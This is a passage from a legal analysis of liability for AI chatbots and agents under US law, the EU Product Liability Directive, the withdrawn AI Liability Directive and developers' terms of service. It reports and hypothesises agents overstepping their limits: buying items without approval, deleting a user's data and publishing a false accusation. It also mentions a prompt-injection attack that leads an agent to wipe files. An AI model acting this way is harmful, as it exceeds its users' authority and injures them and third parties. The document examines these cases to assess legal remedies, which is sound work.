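No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Garcia therefore never had to prove that the app's design caused her son's death, and other courts are free to disagree with Conway.

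The main test of her approach is now in San Francisco, where the County Superior Court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. Despite its title, the coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), does not establish that ChatGPT is a product.

OpenAI has also failed to halt a related federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The estate claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg, who had decided *Bouck v. Meta*, refused to make the estate wait for a state lawsuit over the mother's death. He doubted the state case would resolve every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His decision did not concern whether ChatGPT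 is a product.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. The same month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. OpenAI could argue that the schedule was information, but that argument would be much harder to make if an agent had cancelled her prescription.

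KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) shows that families were still litigating in San Francisco in early December. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Claimants may not need a finding that AI software is a product. In the California case *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge refused to apply product liability to social media platforms, so the claimant relied on negligence. A jury then awarded compensatory and punitive damages against Meta and Google, Hilbert reports.

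### What makes a product defective

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a weak spot in the glass of one bottle. A design defect affects every unit, because the design itself is unsafe. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Under the newer Restatement's risk-utility test, the court compares the danger of a design with its benefits and the cost of making it safer. The claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The test is close to negligence, although the court judges the product instead of the company's conduct.

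Some states make it easier for claimants to win. In California, a claimant can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The claimant can also show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's highest court refused in 2015 to require proof of an alternative design.

### An agent that does not ask first

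Suppose a shopping agent finds that a cake is out of stock and orders one containing peanuts instead. The user's profile lists a child's peanut allergy, but the agent does not ask before substituting. The child eats the cake and is hospitalized. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent is defective if it does not require human approval for high-stakes actions, and the child's family could make that argument.

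Made-up figures can illustrate the risk-utility test. Suppose the agent places 10 million orders a year, and one in 200,000 causes an allergic reaction costing $4,000 on average. That is 50 reactions a year, costing $200,000. If approving an order takes five seconds and users' time is worth $20 an hour, asking users to approve every order would cost about $278,000 a year, more than the harm. But if only 2 per cent of orders involve substitute food for a household with a listed allergy, asking about those would cost less than $6,000 and might prevent most of the reactions. The family should therefore propose the narrower confirmation step. Courts rarely calculate this explicitly, and they may give more weight to a child's injury than its cost in dollars.

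National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that a model's output does not fit design-defect analysis or the search for a feasible alternative. This is a serious problem for chatbots, because it may be impossible to say which change in training would have prevented a particular sentence. It is less serious for agents, because some safeguards can be separate from the model. For example, ordinary software can reject every payment above $300 regardless of what the model generates. A claimant can also point to competitors' safeguards. OpenAI already requires approval for every purchase a dot makes, so another company would struggle to argue that requiring approval was impractical.

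Operator's mistake is harder to classify because OpenAI had designed it to ask for approval. Fowler could more plausibly call the mistake a design defect than a manufacturing defect, by arguing that OpenAI should have blocked payment until he approved the purchase. The purchase did depart from the intended design, as a manufacturing defect does, but that category developed for individual faulty items, and Operator's users presumably all had the same software.

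Failure-to-warn claims are weaker. Conway noted that people who did not read the existing warning, or who already knew the risk, cannot show that the lack of a better warning caused their injury.

### The economic-loss rule

If the agent had ordered 40 harmless cakes instead, the family would probably have no product liability claim. Product liability generally covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself. It does not cover pure economic loss.

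The US Supreme Court explained why in 1986, in a case about ships whose turbines had damaged only themselves. A customer whose product works badly has lost the benefit of the bargain, and can protect against that loss through a contract or warranty. The Court feared that if tort law also covered this loss, contract law would "drown in a sea of tort".

That explanation does not fit strangers, who have no contract. Courts reject their claims mainly for fear that claims would be unlimited. In 2019, California's highest court rejected negligence claims by local businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak forced thousands of residents to leave the area. States apply the rule differently. Florida has limited it to product liability cases since 2013, so a negligence claim there may succeed where a product claim fails, if the developer owed the claimant a duty.

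The rule would defeat product claims over most of the incidents described so far. Heyneman's dispute in Davos and Fowler's eggs involved only money. The gym member was a bystander, and Florida has extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders since 1976. But losing a place on a waiting list is neither an injury nor property damage. Shambaugh complains of harm to his reputation, and Wolf River complains of harm to its reputation and lost contracts. Both would also have to explain why a false statement is not an idea or expression under *Garcia*.

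The data that Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted is a borderline case of property damage, because American courts have disagreed in insurance disputes about whether lost data qualifies. Hugging Face would face a similar question if it tried to recover the cost of repairing its systems.

Consumer-protection law sometimes covers financial losses that product liability does not. Conway allowed Garcia to pursue a claim under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair practices, based partly on the chatbot characters' statements that they were real people. A user could bring a similar claim if a developer promised that its agent would always ask before buying but knew that it often did not. A single unexpected failure, like Fowler's, would be weaker evidence of deception.

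### California's AB 316

In the peanut case, AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that its agent "autonomously caused the harm" by choosing the cake. If Shambaugh sued in California under California law, the agent's user could not use that defence either.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly to blame. Yao therefore describes the statute as barring autonomy only as a standalone defence. Developers may be able to make much the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The statute also does not make software a product or create an exception to the economic-loss rule.

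### Proposals for national rules

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. It would create a federal claim against developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings, among other things. Companies that deploy a system could also be liable, for example if they substantially modified it.

The bill's definition of harm may matter more for consumer agents than its definition of a product, because it appears to include financial and reputational injury. Heyneman and Shambaugh would still have to prove a defect, but their claims would no longer fail merely because nobody was physically injured. Congress has not passed the bill. Like the bill to repeal Section 230, it faces a deadline of January 2027, when Durbin is also retiring.

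In 2024, the American Law Institute started a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. Because courts have decided few AI cases, the institute is drafting principles, which recommend rules, instead of a Restatement, which summarizes existing ones. Courts don't have to follow the principles, but the institute's earlier work on products was very influential. The section that Conway applied came from that work, and Florida adopted it 11 years after it was published.

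Congress could also limit state claims, because most American liability law is state law and a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law (pre-emption). In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought the moratorium might reduce the threat such lawsuits pose to the AI industry, depending on its wording. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill.

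In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Congress does not appear to have passed a general pre-emption statute since. AB 316 is probably more vulnerable than ordinary negligence and product law, because it applies only to AI and the 2025 proposal generally exempted laws that treat AI the same as everything else.

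### Developers' objections

Besides the First Amendment, developers rely heavily on their users' conduct as a defence. Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI, in a case over another teenager's suicide, argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. Misuse can reduce or defeat a product claim, but designers must generally allow for misuse they can foresee. A developer can easily foresee that users will give an agent vague instructions or approve a purchase without reading the details. It has a better defence if a user deliberately turned off a confirmation step.

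OpenAI raises another objection in asking a Florida court to dismiss a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This argument is stronger when a human chose to commit the crime than when the agent itself did something harmful. Conway held that releasing Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk that its makers could control. A court could reach the same conclusion about Dots or Muse, which their developers run and can update.

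Developers can also argue that product law was designed for simpler things than AI agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe that product law was designed for tools with little autonomy and negligence law for people, and that AI agents are neither. But product law already covers machines that act without an instruction at the moment of harm, such as cars that brake automatically. Mukherjee and Chang propose using an AI's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it took proper care, which is close to asking whether they should have added a confirmation step.

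Goldman warns that lawsuits like Garcia's could overwhelm the AI industry, but he also thinks early victories may give claimants false hope. Companies whose chatbots talk to vulnerable people face more danger than companies whose agents mostly shop and make bookings, because the economic-loss rule already blocks most product claims against the second group.

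## The EU's Product Liability Directive and its withdrawn AI Liability Directive

American courts are still deciding case by case whether AI software is a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as one. The manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect injures someone or damages their private property or data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it will not help with most mistakes that shopping and booking agents make.

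EU member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into their national laws by December 9, 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market on or after that date. The text originally said "after 9 December", so a product launched on that day would have fallen under neither directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the wording.

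### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products*, adopted in 2024, lists software as a product in Article 4(1). Recital 13, one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles that help courts interpret them, classes AI systems as software, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. Agents like Dots and Muse are therefore products. The same recital excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product, which matters when an agent publishes something.

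An agent that was on the European market before the cut-off stays under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a later modification may bring an older product under the new rules. Unless product-safety law sets another threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create, change or increase a hazard. An update that lets a search assistant spend money might qualify, but a redesigned menu would not.

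### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under their own name. A travel company that offers a "holiday agent" under its own brand is therefore strictly liable even if it bought the whole system from another company. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns businesses that sell agents about this liability, but adds that they will not have to pay for lost money.

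Article 8 also makes the maker of a defective component liable if the component made the finished product defective. The model inside an agent could be such a component. If the developer and the model maker are both liable, they are jointly liable. The model maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the developer's design or instructions.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A European subsidiary that brings an American company's agent to the EU market could count as an importer. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or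 a trader under its control, supplied the product.

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This probably protects OpenClaw's author but does not cover Muse's free tier. According to recital 14, supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

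Someone injured by an OpenClaw agent might still have a claim against the model maker. A model sold commercially is itself a product, so its maker could be liable even though the author of OpenClaw is not. But the victim would have to show that the model was defective, not just the free software around it. The victim could not use the directive against a private individual who runs OpenClaw at home, because that person is not supplying a product commercially.

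### When an agent is defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large can expect, not what the individual user expected. Unlike claimants in many American states, a European claimant does not have to propose a safer alternative design. Evidence that a competitor's agent asks before deleting files would still help.

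The Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider any ability a product has to learn or gain new features after it goes on sale. Under recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore cannot escape liability by showing that nobody programmed the harmful step.

It is less clear whether every harmful surprise proves a defect. Recital 32 seems to suggest this, but the article's test is the safety people are entitled to expect, and recitals cannot override articles. If an agent made one serious mistake in ten million tasks, its developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The victim would reply that users don't expect an assistant to delete their files without asking, however rarely it happens. The victim has the better argument where a simple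 confirmation step would have prevented the loss.

According to recital 31, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability for an unsafe design by listing every conceivable side effect, so a notice that the agent "can make mistakes" will not be enough. Under the recital, carelessness caused by a lack of concentration also counts as foreseeable misuse. That could help a user who approved a dangerous action by reflex after an agent had asked for dozens of trivial approvals.

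### Updates and attacks by outsiders

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, and was within the manufacturer's control. Developers of cloud agents usually keep that control while they offer the service. If a developer replaces an agent's model and the new one starts deleting files, the developer is responsible for the defect even if the original version was safe.

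The directive does not require manufacturers to provide updates, but they may have to pay for the harm if they leave a security flaw unfixed. A user who negligently fails to install an available update may receive less compensation, or none.

These rules could help victims of prompt injection. Suppose such an attack causes an agent to wipe a user's private files, and the user can show that the agent was less secure than the public is entitled to expect. Under Article 13(1), the developer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, so the user can recover the whole loss from the developer.

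### Proof and disclosure

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. To make this easier, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. This evidence could include the agent's action log. The court can order the developer to present evidence in an understandable form, and disclosure can include compiling a new document. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The developer can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as other messages to the agent.

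Under Article 10, the court presumes that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence the court requires.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. If the law requires an agent to keep a log and it has none, that can be enough.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

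Article 10(4) adds a presumption for technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of this complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how those workings make proof difficult. This should spare many families the cost of hiring an expert to examine a model. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

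### Defences, time limits and contract terms

A manufacturer is not liable if complying with the law caused the defect. It can also use the development-risk defence by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew. By December 2026, a developer would find it very hard to claim that this kind of defect was undiscoverable, since model makers have themselves warned that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. If a product remains within the manufacturer's control after launch, the test can also take account of knowledge gained during that time.

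Victims have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. A liability cap in a developer's terms therefore has no effect on a claim under the directive. National law may not impose a cap either.

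### Which losses count

The directive covers only harm suffered by individuals, so a company cannot use it to claim for its own losses. Article 6 and the recitals divide the losses as follows.

| Loss | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Only if medically recognised |
| Damage to property used privately, or for both private and work purposes | Yes, but not damage to the defective product itself |
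| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Yes |
| Destruction or corruption of data used for work, even partly | No |
| Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination | Not by itself |
| Damage to reputation | Not by itself |

If a victim has suffered damage that the directive covers, the manufacturer must also pay for the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills or lost wages. National law decides whether the victim can be compensated for distress. The 1985 directive did not cover the first €500 of property damage, but the new one has no such threshold (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Victims can therefore claim for smaller property losses, though these may not be worth taking to court.

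### Deleted photographs

Suppose a woman asks her agent to free up space in her online storage, and it permanently deletes 8,000 family photographs. Because these are private data, their loss counts as damage under the directive. She could argue that the public is entitled to expect an agent to ask before deleting files irreversibly, or at least to move them to a recycle bin. A court might even consider the deletion an obvious malfunction and presume that the agent was defective. If the developer replied that she had approved the deletion, the action log should record what she was shown before she approved it.

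Her compensation depends on whether she can get the photographs back. If she has a free backup, she has suffered no financial loss. If a specialist recovers them for €600, she can claim the €600. If they are gone for good, she could receive less than that, because their market value is close to nothing. She may receive a substantial sum only if her country compensates people for distress of this kind.

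If she had used some of the photographs to advertise a business, she could not claim for those under the directive. The agent's developer would then have a reason to ask how she used each file.

### An unwanted purchase

If a user sets a limit of €300 and the agent buys a €900 chair, the directive gives the user no claim. The chair is undamaged and nobody is hurt, so the loss is purely economic. Even if the money in the account counts as property, spending it does not damage or destroy it. The user must rely instead on EU payment rules, the right to return the chair, or a contract claim against the developer. The American economic-loss rule leads to much the same result.

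By contrast, the child who ate the peanut cake could claim for the injury, including treatment costs.

### A false accusation

If an agent publishes a blog post falsely accusing a teacher of theft, the Product Liability Directive does not cover the damage to his reputation or any income he loses solely because of it. If the post causes depression that a doctor diagnoses and treats, he could try to claim for personal injury.

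The developer would reply that the post is information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product under the 1985 directive.

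The teacher could distinguish that case by basing the claim on what the agent did instead of what it wrote. Recital 13 recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", and this software published an accusation that nobody had been asked to check. The argument is reasonable but untested, and it helps only victims with a medically recognised injury. The teacher has a more direct claim under national defamation law. The Munich court's ruling on Google's search summaries suggests that such law can apply to AI output. EU data-protection law also entitles people to compensation for some unlawful uses of their personal data, and the directive does not affect that right.

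### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on September 28, 2022, to work alongside national rules on fault, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). It would have helped claimants, including companies, who had to prove carelessness by any type of defendant, for any kind of loss they could claim under national law. It would not have made anyone strictly liable.

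The proposal would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had failed to take the required care. High-risk systems are those the EU's AI Act regulates most strictly, such as software that screens job applicants. Most consumer agents that shop or book travel would not qualify, so this part of the proposal would have given people harmed by them little help.

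The proposal also contained a rebuttable presumption of causation. The claimant would have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. If the breach was also reasonably likely to have influenced the output or lack of output, the court would have presumed that it did.

The accused teacher, for example, might prove that the developer carelessly omitted a check on factual accusations, but the developer could respond that the same sentence might have passed any check. The presumption would have required the developer to prove this. For systems that were not high-risk, however, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. Someone using an agent privately would generally have faced it only if they had materially interfered with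 how the agent operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

For consumer agents, the proposed AI Liability Directive would have been a modest improvement. It would have partly filled the gap that the Product Liability Directive leaves for financial loss, reputational damage and discrimination. It would also have helped people who sued a careless user instead of a manufacturer. But claimants would still have had to prove fault, and compensation for a lost €600 or a damaged reputation would still have depended on national law.

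### Why the Commission withdrew it

The European Parliament suspended work on the proposed AI Liability Directive until the EU had adopted the AI Act. The Commission then sent an updated version in July 2024, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. That September, the Parliament's research service recommended broadening its scope, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported.

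In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Some in the industry welcomed this as a way to tidy up a patchwork of AI rules, while critics called it a strategic mistake. The proposal's supporters in the Parliament blamed pressure from technology companies, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Axel Voss, the German centre-right politician who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, warned of a "Wild West". But his own political group joined two others in rejecting the proposal in the internal market committee.

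Voss had argued that a common law would be simpler for businesses than 27 national ones (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). That is a fair point, but the proposal would have harmonised only some rules of evidence, leaving the 27 national definitions of fault and damage in place. In December 2025 the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

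The committee had also commissioned a study from Andrea Bertolini, an Italian legal scholar. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, the study found that neither the Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with these systems.

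Holding a single operator liable would help people harmed by agents, because they would not have to work out whether the model, the software around it or a setting caused the harm. But a law limited to high-risk systems would not cover most agents. If lawmakers extended it, they would also have to decide who counts as the operator, and the developer would be a fairer choice than a private user.

### National laws on the eve of the deadline

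Member states have been slow to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Around August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had prepared drafts. Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia had reached the parliamentary stage and were aiming to finish in the autumn. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky reports that five days before the deadline, Austria had consulted the public on a draft, but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

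Delay in implementing the directive matters because individuals generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If an agent deletes someone's photographs in a country without a new law, that person may have to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. The victim might also sue the state for failing to implement the directive. The Court of Justice accepted in 1991 that states can be liable for such failures, in a case about Italian workers who had lost wages because Italy had not implemented a directive protecting employees of insolvent companies.

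Rules will differ even among countries that implement the directive on time. Article 3 generally forbids stricter or weaker national laws, but Article 18 allows some departures from the development-risk defence. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, according to Reed Smith, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making it easier to presume a defect in complex cases. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

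National fault law must cover everything else, including claims against users, claims by businesses, claims against people who give away free software, and nearly all claims for lost money or reputation. In Germany, fault-based producer liability under section 823(1) of the Civil Code runs alongside the strict rules, as IBF Solutions explains. That section protects interests such as health and property but generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. French law more broadly requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and this can include financial loss. Someone in the Melbourne gym member's position would probably have a better claim against a careless user in France than in Germany.

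### Calls for a replacement

The dispute returned to the European Parliament on October 22, 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the AI Liability Directive but that national governments had been very reluctant (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover parts of the problem. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone.

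Socialist and Green members want a new liability law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes and asked why its makers should not pay. The new directive weakens her comparison because it already treats software that injures someone much like an exploding charger, and neither product's maker would have to pay for a purely financial loss.

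Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover harm during testing, and her case for this is stronger. The Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face recover its costs from OpenAI, because the directive compensates only individuals and applies only to products on the market or in use. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the Parliament see a gap here for European businesses as well as individuals. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Commission does not appear to have proposed a replacement for the AI Liability Directive yet.

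## Terms of service and how far they protect developers

Lawmakers have left most financial losses from agents to contract law, and the developers write the contracts. Their standard terms typically make the user responsible for what the agent does and limit what the user can recover. How well these terms protect the developer depends on who brings the claim and where that person lives.

### What users agree to

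OpenAI added a clause on Dots to its terms around September 30, 2026, according to *Apps Used At Own Risk*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Under the November 13 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for the actions dots take for them, including purchases. Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing what the dot does and sends, even though the product's selling point is that it works unprompted.

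The clause covers only what a dot does on the user's behalf. A user who allowed $300 for a chair could argue that the dot was not acting on her behalf when it spent $900.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything Claude does for them, and warn that Actions may not "operate as you intended". The terms also forbid users from using Actions to gain unauthorised access to a system, so if Claude broke into a booking site unasked, Anthropic might argue that the user had broken the contract. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms* shows that this October 2025 text was still in place a year later.

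Meta took the same approach with Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, soon after buying it. AI News' *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions* reports that users must now accept sole responsibility for their agents.

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that supplies the software "as is" and excludes the author's liability for "any claim, damages or other liability". Someone who runs OpenClaw on a commercial model also has a contract with the model maker. In the United States, Anthropic's commercial terms govern anyone who connects to Claude with an API key, but its British consumer terms cover individuals who do so. A British hobbyist may therefore have consumer protections that an American with the same setup lacks.

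| | OpenAI, US terms | Anthropic, US terms | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 1, 2026 (Dots clause: November 13) | October 8, 2025 | Undated standard licence |
| Warranties | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | None ("as is") |
| Liability cap | Payments over 12 months or $100, whichever is greater | Payments over six months or $100, whichever is greater | No liability at all |
| Indemnity from individuals | No, only from businesses | Yes | No |
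| Disputes | Arbitration, no class actions | Courts in San Francisco | No clause |

The OpenAI column comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the liability cap is $240 at OpenAI and $120 at Anthropic. OpenAI also excludes indirect losses and lost data, so the owner of 8,000 deleted photographs might not recover even $240. Anthropic excludes liability for all damages, including direct ones, so its cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce that exclusion.

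Google's general terms of May 2024 cap its liability to American users at $200 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. The indemnity clause, which ConductAtlas quotes, begins "if you're a business user" and so does not apply to ordinary consumers.

Anthropic's American terms require the user to indemnify it against outsiders' claims that arise from the user's use of the service or from Claude's Actions, including lawyers' fees. Anthropic may also take over the defence of a claim at the user's expense. ConductAtlas found such clauses at 233 of the 352 platforms it follows (*User Indemnification of Anthropic Parties*, 2026). Instacart, where Operator bought Fowler's eggs, has one that extends to "AI Agents you enable or that operate on your behalf". A shopper who uses an agent there could therefore owe an indemnity to both the agent's developer and Instacart.

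OpenAI's arbitration clause sends most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They can also use a small claims court, which in California hears individuals' claims of up to $12,500, so the clause doesn't prevent a user with a single moderate loss from going to court.

The ban on class actions matters more, because a lawyer might well sue for 100,000 people who had each lost $31. Under OpenAI's terms, when the same lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service groups them in batches of up to 50. Anthropic's terms contain no arbitration clause or class-action ban, but a user in Ohio would have to sue in San Francisco.

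### The same products in Europe

European consumers get better terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set no fixed cap on its liability to consumers and do not require them to indemnify it. OpenAI promises to provide the service with reasonable skill and care, and consumers can sue in their local courts under the law of the country where they live. An addendum for business use includes both the $100 cap and the indemnity. The European terms also include the clause on Dots, so OpenAI can still argue that a European user was responsible for a purchase.

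Anthropic still caps its liability to consumers in the European Economic Area at six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater. The cap does not apply to death or injury caused by negligence, to fraud, or to any other liability that the law forbids limiting. The liability section of these terms no longer requires the user to indemnify Anthropic. Irish law governs the contract, but Anthropic accepts that consumers may also sue in their local courts under local law.

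Meta changed the terms for its AI agent, Muse, after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and before launching it in Britain in November 2026. The CMA did not publish details of the changes, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). Bambridge compared the British and American terms in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more* (2026) and found that Meta is liable for more of Muse's mistakes in Britain. The difference probably has more to do with the CMA's power to fine companies than with the software. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

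### People who never agreed

The terms do not bind strangers such as the gym member in Melbourne and Scott Shambaugh.

A victim might, however, also be a customer of the same company. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers "any claims arising out of or relating to these Terms or our Services", so the company could argue that a victim with a ChatGPT account had agreed to arbitrate, and many people have one. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, after a woman died of an allergic reaction at a restaurant in one of its Florida resorts. It argued that her husband had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service, but dropped the argument after a public outcry. A court might well refuse to apply OpenAI's clause this broadly, since the victim's own use of ChatGPT would have nothing to do with the harm.

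### Limits in American law

A company that relies on its terms must first show that the user had clear notice of them and agreed. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the terms of ClassPass, a fitness-booking company, because its sign-up screens did not make it clear enough that customers were accepting them.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable. California courts consider how the parties made the contract, such as whether the customer could negotiate, and how one-sided the term is. The stronger the claimant's case on one of these, the less they have to show on the other. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit used this test to strike down Ticketmaster's arbitration clause, partly because rulings in the first few cases could bind other customers who had no chance to take part in those cases.

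Users may well lose this argument. In 2015 a California appeals court enforced YouTube's exclusion of damages against a user whose videos it had removed and then restored without their comments and view counts. OpenAI's opt-out also makes its arbitration clause harder to challenge, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that a similar opt-out gave Uber's drivers a real choice. Since 2011, the Federal Arbitration Act has prevented states from striking down arbitration clauses just because they ban class actions.

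Other limits apply even to terms the user read and understood. A California statute invalidates contracts that excuse a company from its own fraud or wilful injury to others, and the state's highest court held in 2025 that this includes caps on damages for wilful injury. California courts also generally refuse to enforce releases from liability for gross negligence. If internal documents showed that a developer released its agent knowing that it often skipped the confirmation step, the user could challenge the cap on this ground. A single unexplained failure would probably not be enough.

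Disclaimers generally do not bar product liability claims for personal injury. In 1960, New Jersey's highest court ruled for a woman hurt when the steering of a ten-day-old car failed, even though the standard warranty covered only replacement parts. The child who ate the peanut cake could therefore bring a claim despite an "as is" clause.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

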